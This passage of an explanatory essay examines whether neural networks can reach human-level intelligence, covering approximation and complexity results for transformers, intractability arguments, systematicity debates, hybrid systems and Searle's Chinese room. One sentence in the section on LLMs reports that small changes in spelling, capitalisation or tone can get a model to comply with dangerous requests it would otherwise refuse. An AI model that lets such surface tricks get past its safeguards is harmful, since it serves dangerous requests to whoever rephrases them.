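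Researchers already knew from McCulloch and Pitts's work that some network could compute XOR, but they lacked a good way to train hidden units. Rosenblatt's learning rule compared the output unit's answer with the correct one, but the training data contained no correct answers for hidden units. Backpropagation later provided error signals for them.

### What larger networks can represent

In 1989 George Cybenko and, separately, Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White proved versions of the universal approximation theorem. Take any continuous function g whose inputs all lie between 0 and 1, and any margin of error ε above zero. Some network with one hidden layer has an output

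F(x) = v₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + v_Nσ(w_N·x + b_N)

that stays within ε of g(x) for every allowed input. Here σ is an S-shaped function, N is the number of hidden units, and each w is a list of weights, one for each input.

The single-input case shows why this works. A steep S-curve is almost a step, and subtracting a second step that starts slightly further along leaves a narrow bump. Enough bumps of the right heights, added together, can approximate any continuous curve.

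The theorem sets no limit on N, which makes it much less useful in practice. A network that copied a function by dividing each input's range into ten intervals would need 10 bumps for one input, 100 for two and 10¹⁰⁰ for a hundred. Functions with more structure can need far fewer units, but the theorem does not identify which functions these are. It also gives no method for finding the weights and no guarantee about inputs outside the chosen range.

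Recurrent networks are general in a different way, because they can keep computing for as long as a problem requires. In the early 1990s Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved that a recurrent network of fixed size can simulate any Turing machine. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with a finite set of rules and an unlimited memory tape, and it can carry out any computation that a program can.

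The proof depends on storing a list of bits in one unit's activity. One way is to write the list as a fraction in base 4, with the digit 1 for each 0 and the digit 3 for each 1. The list 1, 0 becomes 3/4 + 1/16, or 0.8125. To put a 0 at the front, the network divides by four and adds 1/4, which gives 0.453125. Every extra bit takes another digit, so the simulation needs unlimited precision. A 64-bit number can store at most 32 bits this way. Every real computer also has finite memory, so this limit is not specific to neural networks.

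Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. A neural network running on a digital computer is a program, so it can't do this either, but there is no evidence that people can.

Roger Penrose argues that human thought goes beyond such machines. Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that any consistent system of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, but Penrose holds that mathematicians can see that these statements are true. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, notes that Penrose allows thought to be some kind of computation, but not one a Turing machine can perform. The argument's weak point is its assumption that mathematicians know their own reasoning is consistent, which nobody has shown.

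### The limits of a transformer that answers at once

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it performs the same number of consecutive steps for each token it produces, however long the input is. A longer input adds only parallel work. In 2023 William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed that this limits transformers to solving problems in a class called TC⁰ if their numerical precision grows only with the logarithm of the input's length and they answer without writing anything first.

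TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits can solve in a fixed number of rounds, however long the input is. Each round may use many simple gates at once, including gates that take a majority vote of their inputs. The number of gates may grow as a polynomial of the input's length n, such as n² or n³. Multiplication, sorting and parity are all in TC⁰. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that essentially all known results on transformers without chain of thought place them in this class.

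Tracking a long shuffle is probably outside TC⁰. Suppose five labelled cups stand in a row, and someone swaps two at a time, following a list. A person can keep track by updating the order after every swap. Most theorists expect that no TC⁰ circuit can do this for lists of every length, but nobody has proved it. If they are right, a transformer with a fixed number of layers that has to give the final order immediately will fail on some long enough list.

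Chain of thought removes the difficulty. The model can write down the order of the cups after each swap, and each new line depends only on the previous line and one instruction. The amount of writing determines how much the model gains:

| Steps written for an input of length n | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| About log n | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About n | Everything that takes linear time, but nothing that needs more than quadratic time |
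| A polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |
| Unlimited | Anything a Turing machine can |

P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in time that grows as a polynomial of the input's length. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) also credits Merrill and Sabharwal with showing that transformers that take a polynomial number of steps can solve exactly the problems in P. Several of these results assume a simplified form of attention that averages over only the highest-scoring tokens. They also don't consider how much computation is practical. A problem n tokens long that needed n² steps would require 100 million tokens of working if n were 10,000.

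Extra layers can help as well. In 2025, Merrill and Sabharwal proved that if the number of layers grows with log n, transformers can follow shuffles like this one and can tell whether two points in a network of roads are connected. Doubling the input length then adds only a fixed number of layers. They also found that padding the input with blank tokens, without adding layers, never takes a transformer beyond TC⁰. Blank tokens let the model do more work in parallel but don't give it intermediate results to build on, as written steps do.

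None of these proofs guarantees that training will find the right weights. For example, in 2022 David Chiang and Peter Cholak constructed by hand a transformer that perfectly computes parity, the simple task that exposed the perceptron's limits. But transformers trained to compute parity on short strings usually fail on longer ones unless they write out their steps.

Guerzhoy sorted well-known sceptical arguments about LLMs by the kind of limit they invoke, such as uncomputability or a lack of capacity, and concluded that surprisingly many are really about learning. One example is LeCun's claim that LLMs lack world models, the internal models of how things work that people use to predict and plan. Large networks can probably represent such models, so for Guerzhoy the question is whether they can learn them from text.

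### Is human cognition too hard to learn from data?

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make the most ambitious argument that neural networks cannot reach human-level intelligence. They accept that cognition is computation and that a program with human-like behaviour exists. But they claim that finding it by learning from data is intractable, meaning that the resources required grow so fast that no one could ever supply them for realistic problems.

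The argument uses the difference between checking an answer and finding one. A completed sudoku is easy to check, but solving one may take many attempts. NP is the class of problems whose answers are easy to check, and it includes P, the class of problems that are easy to solve. According to Quanta Magazine (2023), if the two classes were equal, some algorithm would easily solve enormous sudokus, break state-of-the-art encryption and automate the proofs of theorems. Most computer scientists believe the classes are different. If they are right, no efficient method solves every case of an NP-hard problem, because such a problem is at least as hard as everything in NP.

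Van Rooij and colleagues reason as follows:

1. An imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, can draw as many examples as she likes of situations and the ways people behave in them. The examples contain no errors or bias.
2. She may use any method, including ones not yet invented, to find a program that fits in her computer's memory.
3. The program has to choose human-like behaviour only slightly more often than chance, and her method needs only a modest probability of finding such a program. If 10 of 1,000 possible responses would be human-like, for instance, random choice succeeds 1% of the time and her program must do somewhat better.
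4. A separate problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance, supplies examples of inputs and yes-or-no outputs. It comes with a promise that either a small, efficient program predicts every output, or no program of that size does noticeably better than tossing a coin. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling these cases apart is intractable.
5. If Dr. Ingenia had an efficient method, she could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance. She would train on the examples and test the resulting program on new ones. A result above chance would mean that a perfect program existed, and repeated failure would mean that it did not.
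6. Since no efficient method can solve Perfect-vs-Chance, she cannot have one for learning human behaviour.

They conclude that AI systems built in the next few decades will be at best "decoys" that resemble minds without approximating them. They extend this conclusion to single capacities such as language and reasoning, arguing that each already covers an unlimited range of situations.

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) locates the error in step 5. The examples in Perfect-vs-Chance can come from any distribution that an efficient program can sample. Dr. Ingenia's method has to work only on human behaviour, so it might fail on examples from other distributions and still do its job. The proof works only if her method must succeed on every such distribution, which is how the paper's appendix states the requirement. It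 then shows that some efficiently computable functions are not efficiently learnable, which specialists have known since the 1980s.

He tests the proof by replacing "human behaviour" with "the correct labels for photographs in ImageNet", the collection that AlexNet learned to classify. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would imply that this task is intractable too. The same would be true of learning to tell dark images from bright ones by average brightness, which is plainly easy. A class of problems can be NP-hard even though many problems in it are easy.

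One way to repair the argument would be to show that human behaviour is nearly as varied as an arbitrary distribution. People can follow almost any algorithm with pen and paper, including ones whose outputs are very hard to predict from their inputs. Guerzhoy replies that learning may become much easier if the data include the steps people write down. In the cup problem, for example, a transformer that sees the order after every swap only has to learn how to make one swap. He adds that nobody has shown the remaining cases to be unlearnable.

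Any repair would also have to account for inductive bias, the tendency of a learner to prefer some patterns over others that fit the same data. AlexNet, for example, was a convolutional network, which looks for the same small patterns all over an image, and this bias suits photographs. A learner with a bias suited to human behaviour might succeed where a search without that bias would not. Guerzhoy does not claim to have found such a bias or to have proved that AGI is possible.

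Van Rooij and Guest still maintain, in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, that systems built in months or years cannot realistically have people's general abilities. The paper also warns psychologists against mistaking engineered systems for theories of the mind. Guerzhoy restated his objection in 2026. It is strong because it identifies a specific gap in the proof, and closing that gap would require a mathematical description of human behaviour that nobody has.

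The scaling results for language models also count against the broader conclusion. Van Rooij and colleagues hold that existing AI systems fail even the low standard in step 3. But a language model with a loss of 2.530, the smallest in the earlier table, would match the human writer's next token at least 8% of the time on average if it sampled from its own predictions, while a random choice among tens of thousands of tokens would match less than 0.01% of the time. This success at one size doesn't refute the theorem, because the theorem is about how difficulty grows with size, but for the same reason the theorem can't show that any particular system must fail.

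### Would the argument rule out children and evolution?

Children learn human behaviour from a few years of experience. They could not do so if learning it were intractable by every method, as step 2 implies. Evolution gives children a great deal of structure to start with, but Dr. Ingenia may use any method, including one with the same structure built in. The theorem does rule out a learner that succeeds on every distribution, but children are not such learners, since no child could learn to predict the output of a strong encryption program from examples.

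If inherited structure explains how children learn, then evolution had to find that structure. Some psychologists similarly explain how people think efficiently by proposing that evolution equipped them with good shortcuts or specialised mental modules. Rich, Blokpoel, van Rooij and colleagues argued in 2020 that this only moves the intractability from thinking to evolution, which would have had to find the right shortcuts.

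Guerzhoy objects that if physical processes produced people, and producing them was intractable, then either P equals NP or an exponentially unlikely event happened on Earth. He would sooner doubt the widespread belief that P and NP differ than accept such a coincidence. A less drastic explanation is that evolution faced a problem with enough structure to make it manageable. If evolution had 10⁴⁰ trials, a blind search could have tested every program up to about 132 bits long, but the human genome holds about six billion bits. Natural selection must have relied on partial successes that led to better ones, much as gradient descent does.

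Van Rooij and colleagues have a better defence. Evolution produced one intelligent species out of many that might have evolved, whereas Dr. Ingenia has to match human behaviour, a target fixed in advance, which could be much harder. Evolution also had billions of years, so its success does not show that engineers can finish in decades. But this defence limits the argument to imitating people. The proof does not cover building a system that is as capable as a person but behaves differently.

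## Can neural networks combine ideas as systematically as people do?

Neural networks now often recombine familiar words, images and rules in new ways, but they still fail on some combinations that look no harder than the ones they get right. No theorem rules out a network that does better. Researchers disagree about whether ordinary training produces one, and whether good performance would be enough to show that networks combine ideas as systematically as people do. Some ask only that a network combine ideas correctly, while others want a theory of why a mind that can form one thought can also form closely related ones.

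### The argument from systematicity

Anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". Philosophers call this property systematicity, and it is the basis of the best-known argument against neural networks as models of the mind. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn contrast native speakers with a tourist who learns a language from a phrase book. The tourist could memorise how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, but a native speaker who can say one can also say the other.

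The argument runs as follows:

1. People who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. The same holds for countless other pairs of thoughts.
2. A pattern this regular is not a coincidence, so a theory of the mind should explain it.
3. For sentences, the explanation is that both have the same parts and follow the same rule, which puts a noun phrase before a verb and another noun phrase after it. Anyone who knows the words and the rule gets both sentences.
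4. By the same reasoning, the mental representations of the two thoughts must share parts, and mental processes must respond to how those parts are arranged. Fodor and Pylyshyn call such a system a language of thought.
5. In a neural network, one unit or pattern of activity can stand for the whole thought that John loves the girl. Nothing in the design requires the network to have another for the thought that the girl loves John.
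6. The mind is therefore not a neural network at the level of thoughts.

The explanation in step 3 also needs compositionality, which means that a word contributes roughly the same meaning to every sentence it appears in. Idioms don't work this way, since knowing the words "kicked" and "bucket" doesn't tell you that a man who kicked the bucket has died. Fodor and Pylyshyn admit that nobody knows exactly how compositional natural languages are, but they think idioms are the exception.

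Fodor and Pylyshyn make the same argument about inference. Someone who concludes from "John and Mary went to the store" that John went to the store will also conclude this from "John, Mary and Susan went to the store." A network that used separate units for the two premises could make one inference without the other. They call the network's architecture "utterly indifferent" to whether such gaps exist.

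Building a network that handles both sentences correctly would not answer this argument. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, illustrate why with a language of only four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A look-up table with all four would handle every sentence correctly, but it would not explain why every speaker of the language knows all four, because a table could just as easily contain only three.

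Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that networks can behave systematically, since a network can implement a symbolic system, meaning that it can be the machinery on which one runs. Their example is the VAX, a computer of the time that was physically a network of switching elements but processed symbols. The brain might be similar, in which case neural networks would describe its machinery and psychologists would still need symbols to describe thought. *Systematicity redux* (McLaughlin, 2009) presents this as a dilemma for connectionists. If networks can't explain systematicity, connectionism is an inadequate theory of the mind, and if they explain it by implementing a language of thought, connectionism is not an alternative to the language of thought theory.

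The dilemma is much less troubling for engineers. A network that implemented a symbolic mind would still be a network with human-level intelligence, whatever its success meant for psychology.

### Do symbolic systems explain it any better?

In *Explaining Systematicity* (1997), the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa applied the same standard to both sides, comparing the argument with explanations from the history of science, including astronomy. Mercury and Venus never appear on the opposite side of the sky from the Sun. Ptolemy, who put the Earth at the centre, could match this observation only by adding an assumption that tied the two planets' motions to the Sun's. Copernicus needed no such assumption, because in his system both planets orbit closer to the Sun than the Earth does and so always appear near it. A connectionist who simply assumes that the network's weights have systematic values is,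 like Ptolemy, adding an assumption to match the observation.

Symbolic systems have the same problem. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues, 2026) retells Aizawa's example of a program that writes sentences with the words "John", "Mary", "Jane" and "loves". Its rules could allow "John loves Mary" and forbid "Mary loves John". The program is compositional because each word keeps the same meaning in every sentence, but it is not systematic. A symbolic theorist therefore also has to assume that the mind's rules happen to contain no such restrictions.

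Aizawa expanded the argument into a book, *The Systematicity Arguments*, and concluded that neither side explains systematicity. In a review of the book, *Kenneth Aizawa, The Systematicity Arguments, Studies in Brain and Mind*, Phillips (2007) agrees that a good theory must do more than fit the data but suspects that planetary astronomy may be the wrong model for cognitive science.

Goodale and Mascarenhas defend the more modest claim that symbolic systems are systematic by default, though not by necessity. A grammar that lets any name be subject or object needs only one class of names. A grammar that forbids "Mary loves John" needs at least two classes and a rule for each position, so its designer has to do extra work to create the gap. This defence is reasonable, but it lowers the standard, and connectionists can try to meet it too. They would have to show that systematic weights are the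 easiest for a network to find when its training data is varied, which experiments can test.

### How a network can keep track of who loves whom

Paul Smolensky, a leading connectionist, agreed with Fodor and Pylyshyn that making a network systematic takes considerable ingenuity. In the late 1980s he proposed tensor-product binding, which represents each word and each grammatical role as a vector, or list of numbers, and combines them by multiplication.

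For example, let John be (1, 2) and Mary be (3, 1). If a network only added the two vectors, it would get (4, 3) for both "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John", and the result wouldn't show who loves whom. So the roles need vectors too, such as (1, 1) for the lover and (1, −1) for the beloved. To bind a name to a role, the network multiplies each number in the name by each number in the role, which gives four products. It then adds the two bindings. This example leaves out the verb, which would need its own role and longer vectors.

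| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John as lover | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Mary as beloved | 3 | −3 | 1 | −1 |
| **John loves Mary** | 4 | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| Mary as lover | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| John as beloved | 1 | −1 | 2 | −2 |
| **Mary loves John** | 4 | 2 | 3 | −1 |

The two sentences now have different patterns, and the network can recover the parts. To find the lover, it multiplies units 1 and 2 by the two numbers in the lover's role vector, adds the results and divides by 2, then does the same with units 3 and 4. For "John loves Mary" this gives (4 − 2)/2 = 1 and (3 + 1)/2 = 2, which is John's vector. For "Mary loves John" it gives 3 and 1, which is Mary's. The bindings don't interfere because the role vectors are at right angles to each other.

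The method works for any name. If the network receives a vector for Jane, it can immediately represent her as lover or beloved. It can also embed one sentence in another by treating the four numbers for "John loves Mary" as the filler of a new role, such as what Bill thinks. But each level of embedding multiplies the number of units by the length of the role vectors, so deeply nested sentences need a very large number of units.

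Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that Smolensky's network does not actually contain the parts of what it represents. When the network represents "John loves Mary", its units hold 4, −2, 3 and 1, and John's vector is not present until something computes it. In a symbolic system, the symbol for John is present and takes part in the processing. Fodor and McLaughlin also argued that nothing about networks in general requires this kind of binding. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists Smolensky's proposal among several proposed answers to the challenge, and says it was generally unclear whether the models met it.

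The objection about missing parts matters less for what a network can do, because a later layer with fixed weights can recover John exactly for any process that needs it. The other objection is harder to dismiss. Smolensky built the binding operation into the design, so his proposal shows that a network can represent structured thoughts, but not that an ordinary network will learn to.

### Learning made-up languages

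In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested whether ordinary networks learn to combine words systematically. Their test, SCAN, contains about 20,000 commands, such as "walk left and run twice", that a network has to translate into sequences of actions. When Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks on a random 80% of the commands, the best overall design got 99.8% of the rest right.

Further experiments changed which commands the networks saw during training. One training set included "jump" only on its own, while verbs such as "walk" and "run" appeared in every kind of combination. A person who knows what "jump" and "walk twice" mean can work out "jump twice". The networks almost never could, and the best got 1.2% of the new "jump" commands right. They also did badly when the test required longer sequences of actions than any in training, with a best score of about 21%. Their result on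 the random split had been near-perfect because the test commands closely resembled the training commands.

In *Nature* in 2023, Lake and Baroni reported much better results from meta-learning for compositionality. Meta-learning means practising on many related tasks to get better at learning new ones. Lake and Baroni used a standard transformer but changed how it was trained. Each practice task, or episode, had its own small language of nonsense words. Four words stood for coloured discs, and three stood for operations on the words around them. If "fep" meant a blue disc and "blicket" meant "repeat three times", then "fep blicket" meant three blue discs.

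The transformer received several worked examples and a new query in a single input, and had to produce the right discs. The meanings changed from one episode to the next, so the network couldn't rely on memorising them and had to get better at working them out from the examples over 100,000 training episodes. Its weights stayed fixed during testing, so it learned each new language in context, much as an LLM does.

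In the main test, the examples showed one of the colour words only by itself, and the queries combined it with the operations, as SCAN had done with "jump". Twenty-five people who took the same test gave the answer the rules required 80.7% of the time. The network did so 82.4% of the time and made some of the same kinds of mistakes. Lake and Baroni had trained this version partly to imitate human errors, and they trained another, the algebraic model, to follow the rules strictly. GPT-4, the leading LLM of the time, scored 58%.

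Lake and Baroni concluded that they had answered Fodor and Pylyshyn. Goodale and Mascarenhas tested that conclusion on the algebraic model, which Lake and Baroni had described as perfectly systematic. They kept the original worked examples and generated 100 new queries, then tried each query with every assignment of nonsense words to colours and operations. The model answered 51 queries correctly under every assignment, 24 under only some, and 25 under none.

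The model failed on some queries that were very similar to ones it could answer. Suppose H is the only colour word that the examples show just by itself, and R is one that they combine with operations. The model could answer "H surround H after H thrice" but often failed on "R surround H after H thrice". "R surround H" means RHR, "H thrice" means HHH, and "after" reverses the order of the two results, so the answer is HHHRHR. The model gave that answer in 46% of 4,320 trials. Its accuracy was 62% when H stood for green and 16% when H stood for yellow, although the rules are the same for every colour.

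Lake suggested to Goodale and Mascarenhas that the order of the worked examples might be responsible. When they shuffled the examples, accuracy rose to 64%. Order was clearly part of the problem, but a systematic learner should not depend on it. The query also has a second interpretation, and counting that as correct would raise the two scores to 70% and 86%. This ambiguity might also explain some of the 25 complete failures, since a model that always chose the unintended interpretation would never be marked correct.

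The model also had trouble with rules that differed slightly from those in its training, where operations always produced between two and eight discs. It could learn to repeat a disc three times, but not nine times or once. Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, point out that the set-up allowed at most eight discs of output, so the failure at nine may partly reflect that limit. The limit can't explain the failure at one. Goodale and Mascarenhas also retrained the model without any rules that produced four discs, and it could not reliably repeat a disc four times, even though its training included three and five. They expect people would find this easy, but they did not test anyone.

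Woydt and colleagues found that Lake and Baroni's own tests were less demanding than they seemed. In 179 of 200 validation episodes, the combination of operations had already appeared in training under different names, so the model could have recognised a familiar combination and matched the new words to it. On one episode it answered only 41% of queries correctly, partly because it confused the words for "twice" and "thrice". Woydt and colleagues appear to have tested the version that Lake and Baroni trained to make human-like errors, so this evidence is weaker than Goodale and Mascarenhas's results with the algebraic model.

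These experiments show that the right training can make a standard network far more systematic than the ones that failed on SCAN, but not that the network learned to apply rules in general. However, the model was small and had practised only one narrow kind of task, and supporters of neural networks now base their case mainly on systems with much broader training.

### Do large language models settle the argument?

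Lake has continued to defend the approach. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) argue in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* that LLMs undermine the traditional case for symbols in the mind. People used to infer a symbolic mind from abilities that only symbolic systems seemed to have. Neural networks now show similar abilities, so these abilities alone are no longer good evidence that human thought works by manipulating symbols.

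Their examples include a poem in the style of Shakespeare that proves there are infinitely many prime numbers. The training data is unlikely to have contained anything similar. They also cite an analysis of GPT-2, an LLM from 2019, in which about 67% of the sentences it generated had a grammatical structure found in no training sentence. They report that LLMs' new sentences mostly follow the rules of grammar, which suggests that most of the new structures aren't mistakes. The meaning is less reliable, since a grammatical sentence can still be false.

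Griffiths and colleagues think symbols remain relevant. They distinguish the problem a mind solves from the way it solves it. A grammar may correctly describe which sentences English allows even if no brain or network stores it as a list of rules. They suggest that minds and networks both approximate symbolic systems by other means. They concede that the networks learned from language, computer code and mathematics, which are themselves symbolic systems, and from far more data than any child receives.

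Griffiths and colleagues also list failures. A misspelling, a change in capitalisation or a different tone can lead an LLM to comply with a dangerous request it would otherwise refuse. Image generators sometimes attach a property to the wrong object. They conclude that the gap between neural networks and people remains but "is smaller than ever before".

Woydt and colleagues instead conclude from the evidence that networks have not yet learned to combine ideas systematically, because a system with this ability would consistently avoid certain kinds of error. A model can misunderstand a rule and still be systematic if it applies its misunderstanding everywhere, but not if it applies the rule correctly to one colour and incorrectly to another. They think models need to check and revise the rules they infer instead of answering in one attempt, and they regard the recent training of LLMs to reason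 step by step as an important advance in that direction.

The disagreement therefore centres on how consistent people are. Griffiths and colleagues note that people rely on rough heuristics, and that prior beliefs interfere with logical judgement in both people and LLMs. If the standard is human performance, a network may be allowed some lapses. Goodale and Mascarenhas answer that lapses can have causes unrelated to the underlying ability. Someone might misread a sentence about Bill because of a bad experience with a man named Bill, yet be fully capable of understanding it. To defend a network this way, its supporters would have to identify what interfered and show that the errors disappear without it. Following Lake's suggestion about the order of the examples was a test of this kind, and it removed only some of the errors.

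Tests of LLMs also need to separate difficulty combining ideas from ordinary mistakes. Eponon and colleagues cite an experiment in which models specialised in mathematics could solve competition problems but did badly when two primary-school problems were chained together. A model that solves 90% of such problems separately should solve about 81% of chained pairs if its errors are independent, so only a lower score suggests a problem with combining them. Eponon and colleagues conclude that the architecture is at fault and that more scale will not fix it. The experiment can't establish that by itself, because better training might close the gap without a new architecture. Guanghan Ning's puzzle-game tests of Claude Opus 5 suggest that the difficulty remained in the summer of 2026.

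### Symbol-like mechanisms inside networks

A network can give correct answers by following a rule or by relying on a collection of shortcuts. Researchers can investigate which it does by changing the activity inside the network and seeing how its answers change. Yukang Yang, Taylor Webb and colleagues did this in 2025 in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They gave LLMs sequences with a simple pattern, such as "dog cup dog" and "tree pen tree", followed by an incomplete one, "sun hat". The right answer is "sun", because the pattern is ABA.

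They found that the models solved this in stages, using attention heads, the components of a transformer that move information between tokens. Heads in the early layers represented each word by its place in the pattern, so that "dog" and "tree" both became A. Heads in the middle layers used the earlier examples to predict that an A would come next. Heads in the later layers then retrieved the word that A stood for in the current sequence, which was "sun".

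To test this account, Yang and colleagues copied the activity of particular heads from one run of a model into another run with a different pattern. The model's answer changed as expected if those heads carried A and B. Disabling the heads also made the models worse at the task. This is good evidence that ordinary training can produce something close to variables, placeholders that can take any value, without anyone building them in.

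Other studies have found comparable mechanisms. GPT-2 completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Griffiths and colleagues say that some of its attention heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others suppress the repeated name, and others copy the remaining one. But they say the mechanism breaks down when the sentence's grammar changes slightly. So a network can have symbol-like parts without using them everywhere a person would.

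This kind of evidence also leaves the psychological argument unsettled. If LLMs work by implementing symbols, that would support Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim that thought needs symbols, as Griffiths and colleagues acknowledge. But it would also mean that a network can acquire symbols by learning, so engineers would have less reason to add them by hand.

### The case for hybrid systems

Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that symbolic machinery should be added to neural networks. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), he maintained that human thought needs operations over variables, structured representations and a way to distinguish individuals from kinds. He wants a hybrid in which networks learn from data and symbolic machinery applies rules to any value, even an unfamiliar one. His position is often mistaken for opposition to neural networks.

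One of his early experiments illustrates the problem. He trained a network to copy binary numbers but showed it only even ones, which always end in 0. People who see a few such examples assume the rule is to repeat the number, so they copy 1111 as 1111. The network answered 1110, because each output unit had its own weights and the last unit's correct output in training was always 0. A symbolic program that sets the output equal to the input would copy 1111 correctly. Transformers use the same weights at every position, which removes this particular cause of failure, but Lake and Baroni's transformer still could not learn to repeat a disc once.

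Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, announced in January 2024, is a hybrid of a language model and a symbolic engine. The engine derives every consequence it can from the facts of a geometry problem. If that doesn't solve the problem, the language model suggests something to add to the diagram, such as the midpoint of a side, and the engine tries again. For instance, adding the midpoint of an isosceles triangle's base divides the triangle into two identical ones, which shows that the base angles are equal.

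AlphaGeometry, which combines a language model with a symbolic deduction engine, solved 25 of 30 geometry problems adapted from the International Mathematical Olympiad, close to the gold medallists' average of 25.9. The engine alone solved 14, or 18 with hand-written rules for choosing which points and lines to add to the diagram, and GPT-4 alone solved none. The system therefore needed both parts to reach that result, at least with the language models of the time.

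AlphaProof, announced six months later, writes proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. It was trained by reinforcement learning, using the checker to confirm which attempts were correct. Together, AlphaProof and an improved AlphaGeometry scored 28 out of 42 on the 2024 Olympiad, one point short of a gold medal. People had to translate the problems into formal language first, and some solutions took up to three days.

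A year later, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported gold-medal scores of 35 from models that wrote their proofs in ordinary language. These results count against the claim that olympiad mathematics requires a hybrid system. But formal checking guarantees that a proof is correct, whereas experts had to grade the ordinary-language proofs.

Hybrids are also harder to build for subjects without an existing formal language. Woydt and colleagues favour hybrids, but concede that visual patterns and sequences of movement are a serious obstacle for classical symbolic systems. Phillips reports Aizawa's warning that a theory of the human mind with several components, as a hybrid would be, must explain each component and also why the mind divides up in that way.

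Many LLMs can now write a program, run it and use the result. In a July 2025 essay, Marcus argued that OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 had vindicated his case for neurosymbolic AI because they did better with a code interpreter, the symbolic program that runs the code. Defenders of pure networks can reply that people also use tools, and that using a tool doesn't make it part of the brain. The *Parallel Distributed Processing* group argued in 1986 that people do long multiplication by writing symbols on paper and responding to what they have written.

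An ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system to find out what it contributed, could provide evidence in what might otherwise be a dispute about labels. If a model loses most of its ability to apply rules to unfamiliar cases when it can no longer run code, the code interpreter was supplying something the network lacked, and Marcus has a good case for calling the system a hybrid. If the model only becomes slower or makes more mistakes in long calculations, the interpreter was helping it the way a calculator helps a person.

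## Do neural networks understand, or do they imitate?

Some neural networks build an internal model of the subject they learn about, some rely on shortcuts, and many do both. Correct answers alone don't show which a network is doing, because memory, shortcuts and real models can all produce the same score on familiar questions. People also disagree about whether a machine that answered every question correctly would understand what its words mean, or be conscious of anything. Tests of ability can't settle that disagreement, but it doesn't affect whether neural networks can reach human-level intelligence unless the definition of intelligence includes consciousness.

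### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Suppose a network practises adding two-digit numbers, and none of the practice sums involves carrying. It could memorise the sums, learn to add each column separately without carrying, or learn addition. Any of these would get a practice sum such as 23 + 45 right. But 27 + 45 requires carrying, so a network that memorised the practice sums has no stored answer, one that adds columns separately gives 62, and one that learned addition gives 72.

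Shortcut learning is when a network relies on a pattern that holds in its training data but not in general. In 2019 Thomas McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen found a clear case in networks that judged whether one sentence follows from another. In the training data, a sentence whose words all appeared in the previous one usually followed from it. The networks did well on the standard test, but they tended to accept that "The doctor paid the actor" follows from "The doctor was paid by the actor". The standard test contained too few pairs like this to expose the problem.

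### The Chinese room

Some philosophers think that no test of behaviour could be enough to show understanding. In 1980 John Searle imagined himself in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, and he follows the rules to match the symbols by shape and pass others back. The rulebook is so good that the people outside take him for a native speaker, yet he understands no Chinese. A computer running a program also manipulates symbols by rules, so Searle concluded that running a program cannot by itself produce understanding.

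The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* explains that Searle's target was "strong AI", the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally understands. He did not object to simulating thought to study it, as meteorologists simulate the weather. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* quotes a 2010 version of the argument in which Searle concludes more precisely that a program is not enough for consciousness or for intentionality (the way thoughts are about things).

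The best-known answer to Searle's Chinese room argument is the systems reply: Searle is only one part of the room, and understanding might belong to the whole system, including the rulebook. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. He argued that he would then be the whole system and would still understand no Chinese. Defenders can reply that his head would now contain two systems, one that speaks English and one that speaks Chinese, and that his report in English describes only the first. The thought experiment can't rule this out, because its only evidence is what Searle would notice about himself.

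Searle first made his argument about symbolic programs, and in 1990 he extended it to neural networks. He imagined a gym full of people who speak only English, each acting as one unit of a network and passing signals to the others. The gym as a whole answers questions in Chinese, but nobody in it understands them. He added that an ordinary computer can simulate any such network, so the man in the original room could do the same by hand.

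Copeland (1993) argues in *The curious case of the Chinese gym* that both new versions are fallacious. The gym version is weaker because it infers that the whole gym doesn't understand Chinese from the fact that no person in it does. The same reasoning would show that no brain understands Chinese, since no single neuron does. The argument from simulation avoids this mistake, but it depends on the original room argument, so the systems reply applies to it too.

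Churchland and Churchland (1990) answered Searle with a parody. When physicists proposed that light consists of electromagnetic waves, a sceptic could have waved a magnet in a dark room, seen no light and declared the theory false. Waving a magnet does produce electromagnetic waves, but their frequency is far too low for anyone to see them. Intuitions about a man shuffling paper may be equally unreliable when applied to a system as fast and complex as a brain. The parody shows that Searle's intuition needs support from a theory of what understanding is, though it doesn't show that programs understand.

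Searle assumes that the room's answers are always good and then asks what is missing. His argument therefore can't show that a neural network will fail at any task. He could accept that a machine does everything people do and still deny that it understands.

### The octopus

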